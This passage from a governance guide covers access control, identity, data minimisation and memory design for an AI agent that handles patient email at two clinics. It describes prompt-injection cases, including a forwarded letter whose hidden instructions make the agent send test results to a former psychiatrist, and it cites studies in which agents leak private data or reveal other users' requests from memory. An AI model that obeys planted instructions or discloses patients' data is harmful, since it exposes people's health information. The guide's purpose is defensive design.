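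Neither clinic should deploy an inbox agent that can open every record and write to any address, even with the best model in the table, because the possible harm is serious, irreversible and preventable. If ordinary code decides which record is open and where documents can go, the clinic can describe the remaining risks in its analysis. A hostile message might make the agent create a false booking, which staff can delete, or send a patient's results to a doctor already in that patient's file, which is a limited disclosure. A manager at the US clinic could reasonably accept these risks in writing and review them every few months. The Spanish clinic would also have to justify any booking the agent makes without supervision. If the vendor cannot supply the checks on both records and destinations, the clinics should have their staff send documents instead.

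## Giving an agent an identity and limiting its access

A check that lets an agent open only the sender's record, or stops it sending a document to an unknown address, depends on an ordinary access system. The records system has to identify which program is calling, and somebody at the clinic has to decide what that program may do. All four regimes call for access controls, and most of what they require applies to agents as written.

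### What the regimes require

| Regime | Main requirements | Who or what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Protect information with access controls; register and authorise users before giving them credentials; grant, change and remove access according to role, with least privilege in mind | Internal and external users |
| ISO 27001, Annex A 5.15 to 5.18, 8.2 and 8.3 | Set access rules; manage each identity from creation to deletion; protect passwords and keys; review and remove access rights; restrict privileged accounts | Identities, whether of people or of systems |
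| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(a) and (d) | Admit only those with access rights; give each user a unique name or number; verify that whoever seeks access is the one claimed | "Persons or software programs" |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Provide security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised access or disclosure | Any processing of personal data |

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. HIPAA has the most direct wording for agents, because its Security Rule has mentioned software programs since 2003. ISO 27002, the companion standard that explains the Annex A controls, advises separate approval and continuing oversight for identities that don't belong to a person. It allows shared identities only where an organisation needs them. Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't mention accounts or passwords, so the Spanish clinic could reasonably follow ISO for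 the details.

A company can bring an agent within the SOC 2 criteria by treating it as a system component or as a holder of access rights, as 三村 explains in *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (2026), an article on blind spots in SOC 2 access management. Problems arise when the company does not know that the agent exists.

A new employee usually comes with a contract, a start date and a request for an account, but an agent can start work when somebody clicks "Allow" on a consent screen or pastes a key into a settings file. An inventory is therefore the first practice to carry over from employees to agents, and the others depend on it. 三村 recommends that companies record each agent's owner, purpose and permissions when they create it, and check that they can identify it separately from the people it works for. Periodic reviews then cover agents as well as staff. Removing access takes more care than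 before, because closing an employee's account may leave behind an agent the employee built, along with the keys and consents it uses.

How much a hijacked agent could reach depends on its tools and the account those tools run under. To compare three common arrangements, suppose the inbox agent's tools accept any patient number and any address, so only the account limits the agent.

### Borrowing an employee's login

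Marta, a receptionist, opens the agent's settings page, signs in to the records system and clicks "Allow". This process uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to another without sharing a password. The records system issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's program attaches to each request. From then on, the agent's requests arrive under Marta's name and with her permissions.

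*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes cruder approaches, in which some people give an agent their password and others run an agent on their own computer under their own account.

At the next access review, the clinic's manager receives a list of accounts that doesn't include the agent. Marta's entry correctly lists her as a receptionist who can read records and send documents, so the manager approves it.

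An agent hijacked by a hostile message can open every record that Marta can, which in a small clinic is probably all of them. It can also reach her mailbox and shared files if she agreed to that on the consent screen. Markovic (2026) notes in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that OAuth consents stay in place until somebody revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take Salesforce data from hundreds of companies.

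HIPAA requires each user to have a unique name or number so that an organisation can identify and track them, so the US clinic would find it hard to defend letting an agent share an employee's login. The one advantage of a borrowed login is that the agent never has more access than the employee already had.

### Sharing a service key

Alternatively, the vendor's engineers create a service account in the clinic's records system, generate an API key (in effect, a long password for programs) and store it in a configuration file. The agent uses the key, and so do a program that sends appointment reminders and another that compiles monthly statistics.

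This time the reviewer does see an entry, which might list the name as "integration-01", the owner as the IT department, and the permissions as reading all records and sending documents. The reviewer cannot tell which of the three programs needs which permission. Removing a permission might stop the reminders, so the safe decision is to leave them all in place.

Because the three programs share an account, each gets all the access that any of them needs. The statistics program has to read every record, so a hijacked inbox agent can read every record too. If the vendor used a single key for all 300 of its clinics, a malicious message to one clinic could expose patients at the other 299.

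The key is a risk even if no one hijacks the agent. An API key does not prove who is using it, as NIST explains, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds this key can call the records system from anywhere. Replacing it requires engineers to update three programs at the same time, which gives them a reason to delay.

### Giving the agent its own identity

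In a third arrangement, the agent has a name of its own and receives permission for one task at a time.

1. *Registration.* The clinic enters the agent in its directory with an owner, a purpose and a list of the most it may ever do.
2. *Sender.* A message arrives, and the surrounding program looks for the sender in the patient files before the model runs.
3. *Request for permission.* The program proves its identity to an authorisation server with a cryptographic key, and asks for access to deal with this message.
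4. *Token.* The server compares the request with the registration and issues a token. The token contains the agent's name, the patient's number, the permitted actions and an expiry time ten minutes away.
5. *Use.* The model generates a request for a record and the program attaches the token. The records system refuses any patient number except the one in the token.
6. *Expiry.* The token stops working, and the next message needs a new one.

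NIST argues that the essential parts of such a system already exist. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying programs, can supply the cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0 can supply the token. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a key that only the rightful program holds, so a copied token won't work without the key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. Many US health records systems support SMART on FHIR, a version of OAuth that can restrict a program to one patient and one type of data.

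The access reviewer now sees the agent by name, with its owner, its purpose and its maximum permissions. At 400 messages a day, the server would issue about 25,000 tokens over a quarter's working days, too many to review individually. The reviewer has to examine the rules for issuing tokens instead, which takes different skills from reviewing a list of employees.

A hijacked agent could access only one patient's record for ten minutes, and it would not receive a token for any record in response to a stranger's email.

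Some parts of this design are unfinished. OAuth was designed for one person authorising one program, but the inbox agent works for a whole front desk and replies to patients who may have no account at the clinic. It is therefore unclear whom the token should name as the person the agent acts for. The clinic could name the patient and list the front-desk manager as the agent's owner, but that is a local convention. Another problem arises when agents pass work to other agents, because each should receive less authority than the one before. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to address this. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that people expect finer control from identity systems than current ones can give.

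A clinic whose records system only offers broad accounts can still get part of the benefit of limited access. The program surrounding the model holds the broad key, keeps it from the model and runs the patient check in its own code. This protects against hostile messages if the code is correct, but not against someone stealing the key.

### How organisations log their agents in

Borrowed logins and shared keys appear to be common. In autumn 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity. Forty-four per cent said their agents used static API keys, 43 per cent usernames and passwords, and 35 per cent shared service accounts. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many organisations use several methods.

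Dimensional Research carried out an earlier survey of 353 IT professionals for SailPoint in 2025. Eighty per cent reported that agents had taken unintended actions, and 23 per cent said somebody had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. 三村 adds that 68 per cent of respondents could not tell the actions of people and agents apart, and 82 per cent had found agents they did not know they had.

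Markovic's article uses anonymised records from the systems of Nudge Security's customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median was seven agents, and about 44 per cent had more than ten. More than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own settings and permissions to check. Some platforms gave agents their own accounts, but agents often used the consent or key of the employee who had set them up, or a team's shared connection.

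All of these sponsors sell products for the problem they measured. Strata and SailPoint sell identity software, Nudge Security sells tools for finding unapproved applications, and 三村 draws on a sponsored article by Token Security, which sells identity protection for agents. The surveys also rely on what respondents know, and a company that keeps no inventory can only guess how many agents it has. Nudge's records don't have that weakness, but its customers already pay for monitoring and may not be typical.

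The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The general finding is more believable, partly because NIST, which has no product to sell, describes the same habits after reading public comments and talking to companies. It calls sharing login details with agents a common pattern.

### What access control leaves out

Suppose the clinic has fully implemented the third arrangement. A patient forwards a letter from a private hospital and asks for an appointment to discuss it. The letter contains hidden instructions to send her test results to a psychiatrist she stopped seeing two years ago, whose address is still in her file. The agent has a valid token for the right patient, and the psychiatrist is on the list. The agent sends the results, although the patient never requested this and would have objected.

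Access control identifies who is acting and limits what they can reach, but it doesn't establish whose wishes the action serves. For most of its history it didn't need to, because the name on an account showed fairly reliably what the account was for. Marta decides to send a letter, and the clinic can hold her to account if she had no good reason. A reminder program has a purpose that a developer fixed in code. Token Security lists this link between identity and purpose among the assumptions that agents break. The inbox agent keeps the same name and permissions even when text it has just read changes what it is trying to do, which is the confused deputy problem again. A reader commented under the NIST article that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does with them.

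No identity standard lets an agent distinguish a patient's real request from one that someone planted in a letter. But a clinic can reduce how many planted requests succeed by limiting each action as well as each account. These limits cover what the agent may do, to whom, and how much.

An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "payments". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission in structured detail. The standard's example is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. If an agent with that permission reads a hostile invoice, it cannot pay a different merchant or a larger sum, but it could still pay that merchant 123.50 euros when nothing is owed.

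Setting limits like this requires knowing in advance what a task involves, which is easy for a payment and hard for an open-ended job. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at the start. They also ask what happens when an agent combines individually harmless data into an answer the user has no right to see. The clinic can write down limits for its inbox agent because the agent has few kinds of task.

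### A permission table for the clinic

| Action | Check in ordinary code | Amount | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Program opens no record | One reply per message | Not applicable |
| Read a record | Sender's address matches the patient's file | One patient per message | Staff identify the sender |
| Book, move or cancel an appointment | Appointment is for the same patient, and any new slot is free | Two changes per message | Staff deal with it |
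| Send a document | Document is from the same patient's file, and the recipient has an open referral there | Three per message, 60 a day | Staff send it |
| Reply with patient data | Address matches the file, and the text has no links or images | One reply per message | Staff reply |
| Change contact details, search across patients, export or delete records | None, because the agent has no permission | Zero | Program refuses |

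These numbers are examples, and the clinic should set its own based on a trial. If one message in ten asks for a document, the agent sends about 40 documents a day, so a daily limit of 60 leaves room for busier days. Without the daily limit, 400 hostile messages could release 1,200 documents before anybody noticed, even with the limit of three per message.

The recipient check requires an open referral, so it is stricter than a search for the address anywhere in the file. The former psychiatrist would fail it, and the document would go to a member of staff. This creates more manual work, since patients sometimes have good reasons to send results to a doctor who has no referral. The clinic also has to close referrals when treatment ends, which it may not have done consistently before the check was introduced.

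Someone could still plant a request that passes every check, such as one to send the patient's results to a specialist treating her for something else. In Spain, staff would probably have to confirm the actions in the rows for appointments and documents, because the AEPD takes a stricter position on supervision.

The clinic should decide who may change the table. If the vendor can edit it remotely, the limits hold only as long as the vendor chooses to keep them. Any action not listed in the table should be blocked, so that a tool the vendor adds later can't be used until someone at the clinic approves it.

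The table could also help with a weakness of the vendor's SOC 2 report, which is that the auditor tests controls against the vendor's own commitments. If the vendor promises customers that documents will go only to recipients with an open referral, the auditor has a definite commitment to test against, and can test the check on recipients without judging the model's behaviour.

### NIST's work on agent identity and controls

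NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it influences auditors and American regulators. A 2021 US law requires HHS, when deciding on HIPAA penalties, to consider whether an organisation followed recognised security practices, including ones based on NIST's work. NIST has two projects on agent access, but neither has produced a finished set of controls for agents.

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies can use commercially available products to identify agents, grant them permissions, link them to the people they act for and trace their actions. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Some of the project's questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*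 (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as still planned. NIST has meanwhile been publishing a series of articles on the subject. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

Guidance on token security is further along. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, prepared with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes how they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers, not specifically for AI agents, but the inbox agent's vendor could apply much of the advice to its own tokens.

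The other project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, made by tailoring a general baseline. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. An overlay for single agents would be close to what the clinics need, since they could use it to see which controls to expect from a vendor.

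As of December 2026, NIST's two control overlays for AI agents do not exist yet. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists both as proposed. The only outline NIST has offered for download, from January, covers predictive AI. The project changed its name on 20 October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the overlays may appear under the old abbreviation, COSAiS, or the new one, COSIS.

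The identity project's first phase also leaves out agents from outside an organisation. The clinics will soon get messages from these agents, if they haven't already, because patients can have a personal AI agent write to the clinic for them. The message would come from the patient's address, and the surrounding program would issue a token for the patient's record whether or not the patient had asked for anything.

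## Limiting the personal data an agent uses and remembers

A token that limits an agent to one patient's record for ten minutes still gives it access to the whole record. Suppose Elena, a patient at the Spanish clinic, emails to move Thursday's appointment to next week and asks the clinic to send her latest blood results to her endocrinologist, Dr Ruiz. Her file covers eleven years and runs to 60 pages, including a psychiatrist's letters, notes on a miscarriage and two relatives' phone numbers. The agent needs none of these for her request, but the clinic's permission table would let it read them all.

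### The legal limits

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply here. Purpose limitation means that an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes require. Storage limitation means that the organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require. Article 25 adds data protection by design and by default. The controller must build the principles into its systems, and the default settings must limit how much data is collected, how much it is used, how long it is stored and how many people can access it.

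HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires the US clinic and its vendor to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum that the purpose requires. They need a specific justification to use an entire medical record. The standard doesn't apply when a clinic discloses PHI to a healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests PHI for treatment. The US clinic could therefore send a specialist more than the blood results without breaching it. But this exception doesn't cover a clinic's internal uses, and the vendor isn't a healthcare provider, so the standard probably still limits what the agent reads while preparing the disclosure.

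SOC 2 covers this in two optional categories, confidentiality and privacy. The confidentiality criteria, C1.1 and C1.2, require a company to identify, protect and dispose of confidential information in line with its objectives. The privacy criteria cover personal information. P4.1 limits its use to the purposes in the company's objectives, so a vendor that has told customers it uses patient data "to provide and improve the service" has set itself a very loose limit. P4.2 and P4.3 cover retention and disposal, and P5.1 and P5.2 cover people's access to their data and corrections to it. Annex A of ISO 27001 has controls for deleting information, masking it and preventing leaks (8.10 to 8.12).

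All these rules rely on someone being able to say beforehand which data a task needs. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, points out that the GDPR was written when people mostly decided how to use data, for purposes they had already defined. Someone who designs a booking form decides once that it needs a name, a date of birth and a phone number, but an agent decides what it needs during the task, based on the message and whatever it has read so far. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen argues that systems with open-ended objectives fundamentally challenge the law's assumptions about purpose limitation and consent.

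The AEPD thinks agents change data minimisation less. In one of its examples, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which exposes every other guest, or ask the organiser about that one employee. The AEPD points out that it hasn't specified whether a person or an agent does the work, because minimisation depends in both cases on how the process is designed and what instructions are given. This is convincing for the inbox agent, which has only a few kinds of task, but less so for a general assistant that accepts any request, since nobody could write down in advance what data it would need.

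### A purpose for each step

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces a British version of the GDPR with the same principles. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. "Handling patient messages" would be too broad because it could justify almost any search of Elena's file. The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. The AEPD adds that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, and that minimisation applies to each operation and to the whole process. For example, a program that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and a program that sends the email doesn't need to analyse its content.

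For Elena's request, the clinic could write the following list.

| Operation | Data the agent needs | Data it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment | Thursday's booking, its length, and free slots | Reason for the visit, and other patients' names in the calendar |
| Find the results | Date, type and reference number of recent reports | The results themselves |
| Check the recipient | Dr Ruiz's address and whether the referral is open | Text of the referral letter |
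| Reply to Elena | New time, and confirmation that the results have gone | Any detail about her health |

An agent that keeps to this list would expose less of Elena's data than the clinic's current routine does. A receptionist who attaches a blood report usually sees it, but with the agent, neither the receptionist nor the model would. The AEPD mentions the ability to use sensitive data without exposing them to staff as a reason to consider agents as a privacy measure.

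### Broad searches

An agent can take in excess data with its first tool call. If the vendor gave the agent a tool that returns the complete file, all 60 pages enter the model's context, and the model processes the psychiatrist's letters again at every later step. If an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the letters.

The remedy is to give the agent narrower tools: one that returns a patient's appointments, one that lists test reports by date, and one that checks whether a named doctor has an open referral. Ordinary code controls which fields each tool returns. The AEPD recommends filtering the values in tool calls to limit the amount and category of data, and says agents should not rely on "brute force" data volume to be effective.

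Narrow tools make the agent less capable. If Elena had asked for "the results from before my operation", the agent would have needed the date of the operation, which none of the three tools returns, so the request would have gone to a member of staff. A narrow query can also cause mistakes. The AEPD describes an agent that treats the incomplete data from a poorly written query as complete and then carries out the wrong tasks. If the laboratory issued Elena's results in two parts, a query for the latest report would find only the second part, and Dr Ruiz would get incomplete results.

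Companies and experts who spoke to the ICO disagreed about this trade-off. Some wanted users to choose in advance which information an agent can reach for each purpose, perhaps allowing more access as the system proves reliable. Others preferred to give agents more context from the start so that they perform better and personalise their results. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Starting with narrow access is the better choice for the clinic. It can count how often staff have to step in, and add a tool where the number is high. Narrow access also saves money, since a model costs less to run when it processes two pages instead of 60.

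### Whole documents

The agent can send Elena's blood report without reading it. The model needs only the report's reference number, which the program uses to attach the file to the outgoing message. The report's text never enters the model's context, the text the model works from.

Sometimes the agent has to read a document, such as a hospital letter that a patient forwards when asking for a suitable appointment. The program can first remove the fields that the task doesn't need, such as an insurance number or a relative's address. The AEPD also warns about hidden metadata, which may include a file's authors, locations and editing history. It suggests that small language models could sort and clean data as it passes between steps.

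These controls require preparation and can fail. Someone has to label the clinic's documents by patient, type and date before the agent can select one by its label, and old scans may have no labels. The AEPD acknowledges that cataloguing emails, minutes and reports takes considerable resources. An agent that reads only the label can't detect that a report filed under Elena's name belongs to another patient. A filter that removes anything resembling an identity number might also remove a test value.

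The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, describes a similar sequence of controls for companies that collect web pages to train models. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), has the company define precise criteria before collection and exclude certain categories of data and certain websites. After collection, the company filters the data and, where feasible, anonymises or pseudonymises it. The same order makes sense for an agent, because limiting the fields a tool returns is more reliable than filtering them afterwards, when a filter can miss something.

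A simpler alternative is to tell the model to use only the data it needs. Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *AgentDAM*. They gave web agents tasks on simulated shopping, discussion and software-development sites, along with private material that was only partly relevant, and checked whether the agents entered irrelevant sensitive details into the sites. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all did so at times, even though nobody was attacking them. Privacy instructions reduced these leaks but did not eliminate them. The researchers also found that watching an agent work gave a more realistic picture than asking a model questions about privacy. A clinic should therefore give little weight to a vendor's demonstration that an agent can correctly explain what it must not disclose.

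Those models are old, and current ones may well do better. But an agent that handles 400 messages a day and includes an unnecessary health detail in one reply in a thousand would still make that mistake about twice in a five-day week.

### Inferences about health

An agent can also create personal data that nobody gave it. Elena's request mentions blood results and an endocrinologist, so the model might add the note "diabetes follow-up" to her new booking. But Dr Ruiz is treating her thyroid, and her record contains no diabetes diagnosis. The note would be incorrect health data that everyone with access to the calendar could see.

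The GDPR classes health data as special category data, along with data on matters such as religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless one of its exceptions applies. The ICO says an agent may infer and use special category data even when its purpose doesn't involve them. An organisation should assess whether this could happen. If so, it needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception, and should tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, it can restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences. The ICO adds that explicit consent will be hard to obtain properly unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without the sensitive data.

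The clinic can normally rely on Article 9's healthcare exception for the records it needs for treatment. It's doubtful that the exception covers an agent's guess that isn't needed for a booking. A hotel whose agent deduces a guest's illness from an email about a fridge for medicines would have more trouble, because the hotel probably never identified an exception. The EDPB's draft on web scraping covers accidental collection. According to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, which reproduces the board's press release, an EU court ruling may help companies that collect special-category data incidentally and take measures to prevent it. The board stresses that Article 9 has no general exemption, and the draft doesn't deal with agents.

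The simplest control is to remove fields where the agent could record an inference. The booking tool can require an appointment type from a fixed list, such as "consultation, 20 minutes", instead of accepting free text. Staff then lose notes that are sometimes useful, such as a reminder that a patient needs an interpreter, unless the list has options for them.

The clinic should allow the agent to make some inferences about health. It instructs the agent to pass medical questions to a nurse, so the agent must recognise that "a tight feeling when I climb the stairs" may be a symptom. The agent can send such a message to the nurse without generating a suspected diagnosis.

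Restricting the agent's output also doesn't cover the intermediate reasoning that many models generate before they act, which the surrounding program may store. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) found that this reasoning often contained users' sensitive data. When models reasoned for longer, their final answers became more cautious, but their reasoning contained more private data. A stored copy of the reasoning could therefore mention diabetes even if the booking and the reply don't.

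### What the agent remembers

A language model retains nothing between tasks on its own, so developers add a separate memory. CIANum distinguishes the context, which the system deletes when a task ends, from stored memory, which it can use again in later tasks. The AEPD divides long-term memory into three types, and each could contain something from Elena's request:

- semantic memory stores facts, such as "Elena sees Dr Ruiz and prefers mornings"
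- episodic memory stores past events, such as her message and the steps that dealt with it, as an example for later tasks
- procedural memory stores rules, such as "offer three slots when a patient wants to move an appointment".

The rule contains no personal data and could help with every later request. The other two types need more justification. The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores complaints to improve its future answers. The AEPD asks whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for this, and what makes it lawful to use one customer's data when dealing with another.

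A shared memory can also leak one user's data to another. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked two agents that stored earlier requests as examples. One of the agents worked with medical records. With only an ordinary user's access, the researchers wrote prompts that made the agents reveal other users' requests. The AEPD describes the same danger for its customer-service agent if the memory has no internal divisions.

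The AEPD's main recommendation is to divide the agent's memory. Designs range from a single store, where the agent picks out what is relevant, to separate stores for each process, case and user. The inbox agent could have a common store for the clinic's rules and a small one for each patient's open request. The program would load Elena's store only after the sender passed the same check that controls access to her record, so the agent would have no patient data from memory when handling a stranger's message.

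Separate stores prevent the agent from learning directly from earlier patients' cases. The vendor can recover some of the benefit by turning cases into general rules, but removing a name may not be enough to anonymise a case. "A patient of Dr Ruiz who had a miscarriage in March" may well identify Elena to anyone who works at the clinic. The EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, which set three tests, according to Europrivacy: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it with other data about that person, or infer something about the person from it. Data that pass all three tests, as the rule about offering three slots easily would, are safely anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis.

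Data in an agent's memory should also be kept only for a limited time. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that persistent memory raises the risk of unexpected retention. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods for each category of data and each component, and regular checks to remove outdated entries and forgotten passwords. It also suggests switching off persistent memory for tasks that don't need it. The AEPD points out that a prompt telling an agent to disregard stored data doesn't have the same effect, because the data remain.

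The clinic might delete Elena's store 14 days after the agent closes her request. If she writes on day 20 about "the results you sent", the agent will have to look them up again or ask what she means. During a trial, the clinic can measure how often patients refer back to earlier messages and after how long, and use this to set the period. Deleting early loses little here, because the clinic's own records still include the appointment and the document it sent.

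### Reuse in a later task

Suppose the clinic sets no expiry date on the agent's memory, and three months later Elena asks for a certificate to show her employer that she attended an appointment. The agent finds the earlier request and drafts a certificate saying that she attended "in connection with blood tests for her endocrinologist". The certificate goes to Elena's own address, so it passes the access checks. She forwards it without reading it closely, and her employer learns something about her health.

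Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure in *CIMemories*. They created artificial users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave models a series of writing tasks. An attribute such as a medical condition was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate to reveal in others. Models revealed up to 69 per cent of the attributes they should have withheld. GPT-5's rate was 0.1 per cent after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. It rose to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model revealed different attributes on different runs.

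A test with only a few tasks would therefore have made GPT-5 look almost perfect. The models that leaked less often also did worse at their tasks, and instructions to protect privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its exact leak rates are weak evidence about current models. But any leak rate above zero adds up over many tasks, which is a reason to limit what the memory contains instead of relying on the model to choose what to share.

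The clinic can use a certificate template with three fields: the patient's name, the date and the time. The program fills them from the calendar. The wording will be stiff, and a patient who needs something unusual will have to ask staff.

The vendor may also want to reuse the data, for instance to train a model on the clinic's messages. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of use for another purpose, which could be lawful but needs separate assessment. If the clinic itself plans to use data it already holds for a new purpose, it must tell patients first.

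Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that they obtained through agents or similar tools, according to the *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission published on 4 December. The commission, which supervises several of the largest technology companies under the GDPR, told the companies that this would not comply with the regulation, and they committed not to do it. It is also concerned about people who write to someone with an agent, because they probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. The statement deals with consumer services, which differ somewhat from a clinic's inbox, but a vendor that wants to train on patients' emails should still expect any European authority to challenge the plan.

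### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives Elena the right to get a copy of her data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have data erased. The clinic normally has one month to respond. HIPAA gives American patients access to a "designated record set", which includes records that a clinic uses to make decisions about individuals. The clinic must provide access within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Patients can also request amendments, but they have no general right to erasure under HIPAA. If the agent's memory of a patient affects how it handles that patient's requests, the US clinic may have to include that memory in the record set.

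Staff know where the medical record is, but other copies of the data are harder to find. CIANum gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily tell whether the data is still in the agent's memory, and the agent may keep using it. A person may also not know which agent collected the information, where it went or which organisation to ask.

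Search indexes cause a similar problem. To let an agent search by meaning, a program splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers, and stores the numbers with the passage or a link to it. If staff delete a letter from the file but nobody updates the index, the agent may still find passages from the letter.

| Place | What may remain | What makes removal possible |
|---|---|---|
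| Patient's memory store | Summaries of earlier requests | A patient number on every entry, and automatic expiry |
| Shared examples | A real message, kept as a model for others | Using invented messages instead |
| Search index | Passages from deleted documents | A link from each passage to its source, so that both go together |
| Logs | Prompts, reasoning and tool results | References to records instead of their content, and fixed periods |
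| Backups | Older copies of all of these | Expiry, and a list of deletions to repeat after a restoration |

The AEPD requires organisations to design both memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights. It recommends a memory that staff can search, with functions to delete entries and restrict their use. For components that serve several processes, such as the language model, it advises storing only the origin and type of each request. The organisation can then keep the content in a separate log for each process. Adding patient numbers and source links takes little work when the vendor builds the system, but adding them later may mean reprocessing every stored passage.

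Correction can be harder than erasure. If Elena discovers the note about diabetes, the clinic has to correct the calendar and also find out where the idea came from. The ICO describes a lettings agency whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If a future agent draws on many sources and makes its own inferences, both the original error and its effects may be difficult to trace. CIANum adds that several memories in one system can become inconsistent, so outdated information keeps circulating between agents. At the clinic, a summary in Elena's memory store could reintroduce the diabetes note after staff have deleted it from the calendar. To prevent this, the program should store the source of each remembered fact and delete the fact when staff correct the source.

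The right to erasure has limits. Spanish law requires clinics to keep clinical records for at least five years after each episode of care ends, so the clinic can refuse to delete Elena's blood results from her file. It would struggle to use that law to justify keeping the agent's copies, because keeping the file already meets the requirement. If the vendor has trained a model on her messages, her data is much harder to remove. CIANum notes that the French data protection authority has found it can be complex even to identify and delete one person's data in a training set.

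Requests for access and erasure will often arrive in the same inbox as other messages. The agent should recognise them and pass them to staff without answering. Otherwise, someone who has taken over Elena's mail account could ask for a copy of everything the clinic holds about her and get all 60 pages.

The clinic can check before launch whether deletion works. It invents a patient whose letter contains a phrase that appears nowhere else, lets the agent handle a few requests, and then asks the vendor to erase the patient's data. If a search of the memory, index and logs finds the phrase, the vendor has missed a copy.

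## Responsibility when an agent calls outside services

Elena's email passes through several companies before anyone at the clinic reads it. The vendor's program runs on a cloud host's servers and sends the text to a model provider, because a small vendor rarely runs its own model. If Elena attaches a scanned letter, the program also sends the scan to a text-recognition service the vendor rents. The agent then calls the clinic's records system, which another company supplies, and it may look up a laboratory's opening hours on a public website. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*, a law firm's summary of the AEPD's guidance, describes each such call as a partial export of data, which even the controller may not see.

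If one of these companies leaks Elena's results, the four regimes assign responsibility by role. The ICO says one of the new risks agents bring is that these roles are hard to work out along an agent's supply chain.

### Roles in the supply chain

The GDPR column applies to the Spanish clinic and the HIPAA column to the US clinic. The last two columns show how each party would appear in the vendor's own SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 system.

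| Party | GDPR | HIPAA | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Controller | Covered entity | Customer ("user entity") | Customer |
| Agent vendor | Processor | Business associate | Service organisation | Certified organisation |
| Model provider | Sub-processor | Subcontractor | Subservice organisation | Supplier |
| Cloud host | Sub-processor | Subcontractor | Subservice organisation | Supplier |
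| Text-recognition service, rented by the vendor | Sub-processor | Subcontractor | Subservice organisation or ordinary vendor | Supplier |
| Records system, chosen by the clinic | The clinic's own processor | The clinic's own business associate | Usually outside the vendor's system | Usually not the vendor's supplier |
| Public website | No role if it receives no personal data | No role if it receives no PHI | Usually none | Usually none |

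A sub-processor is a processor that another processor engages. A subservice organisation is a supplier whose controls a service organisation needs, together with its own, to meet its commitments to customers.

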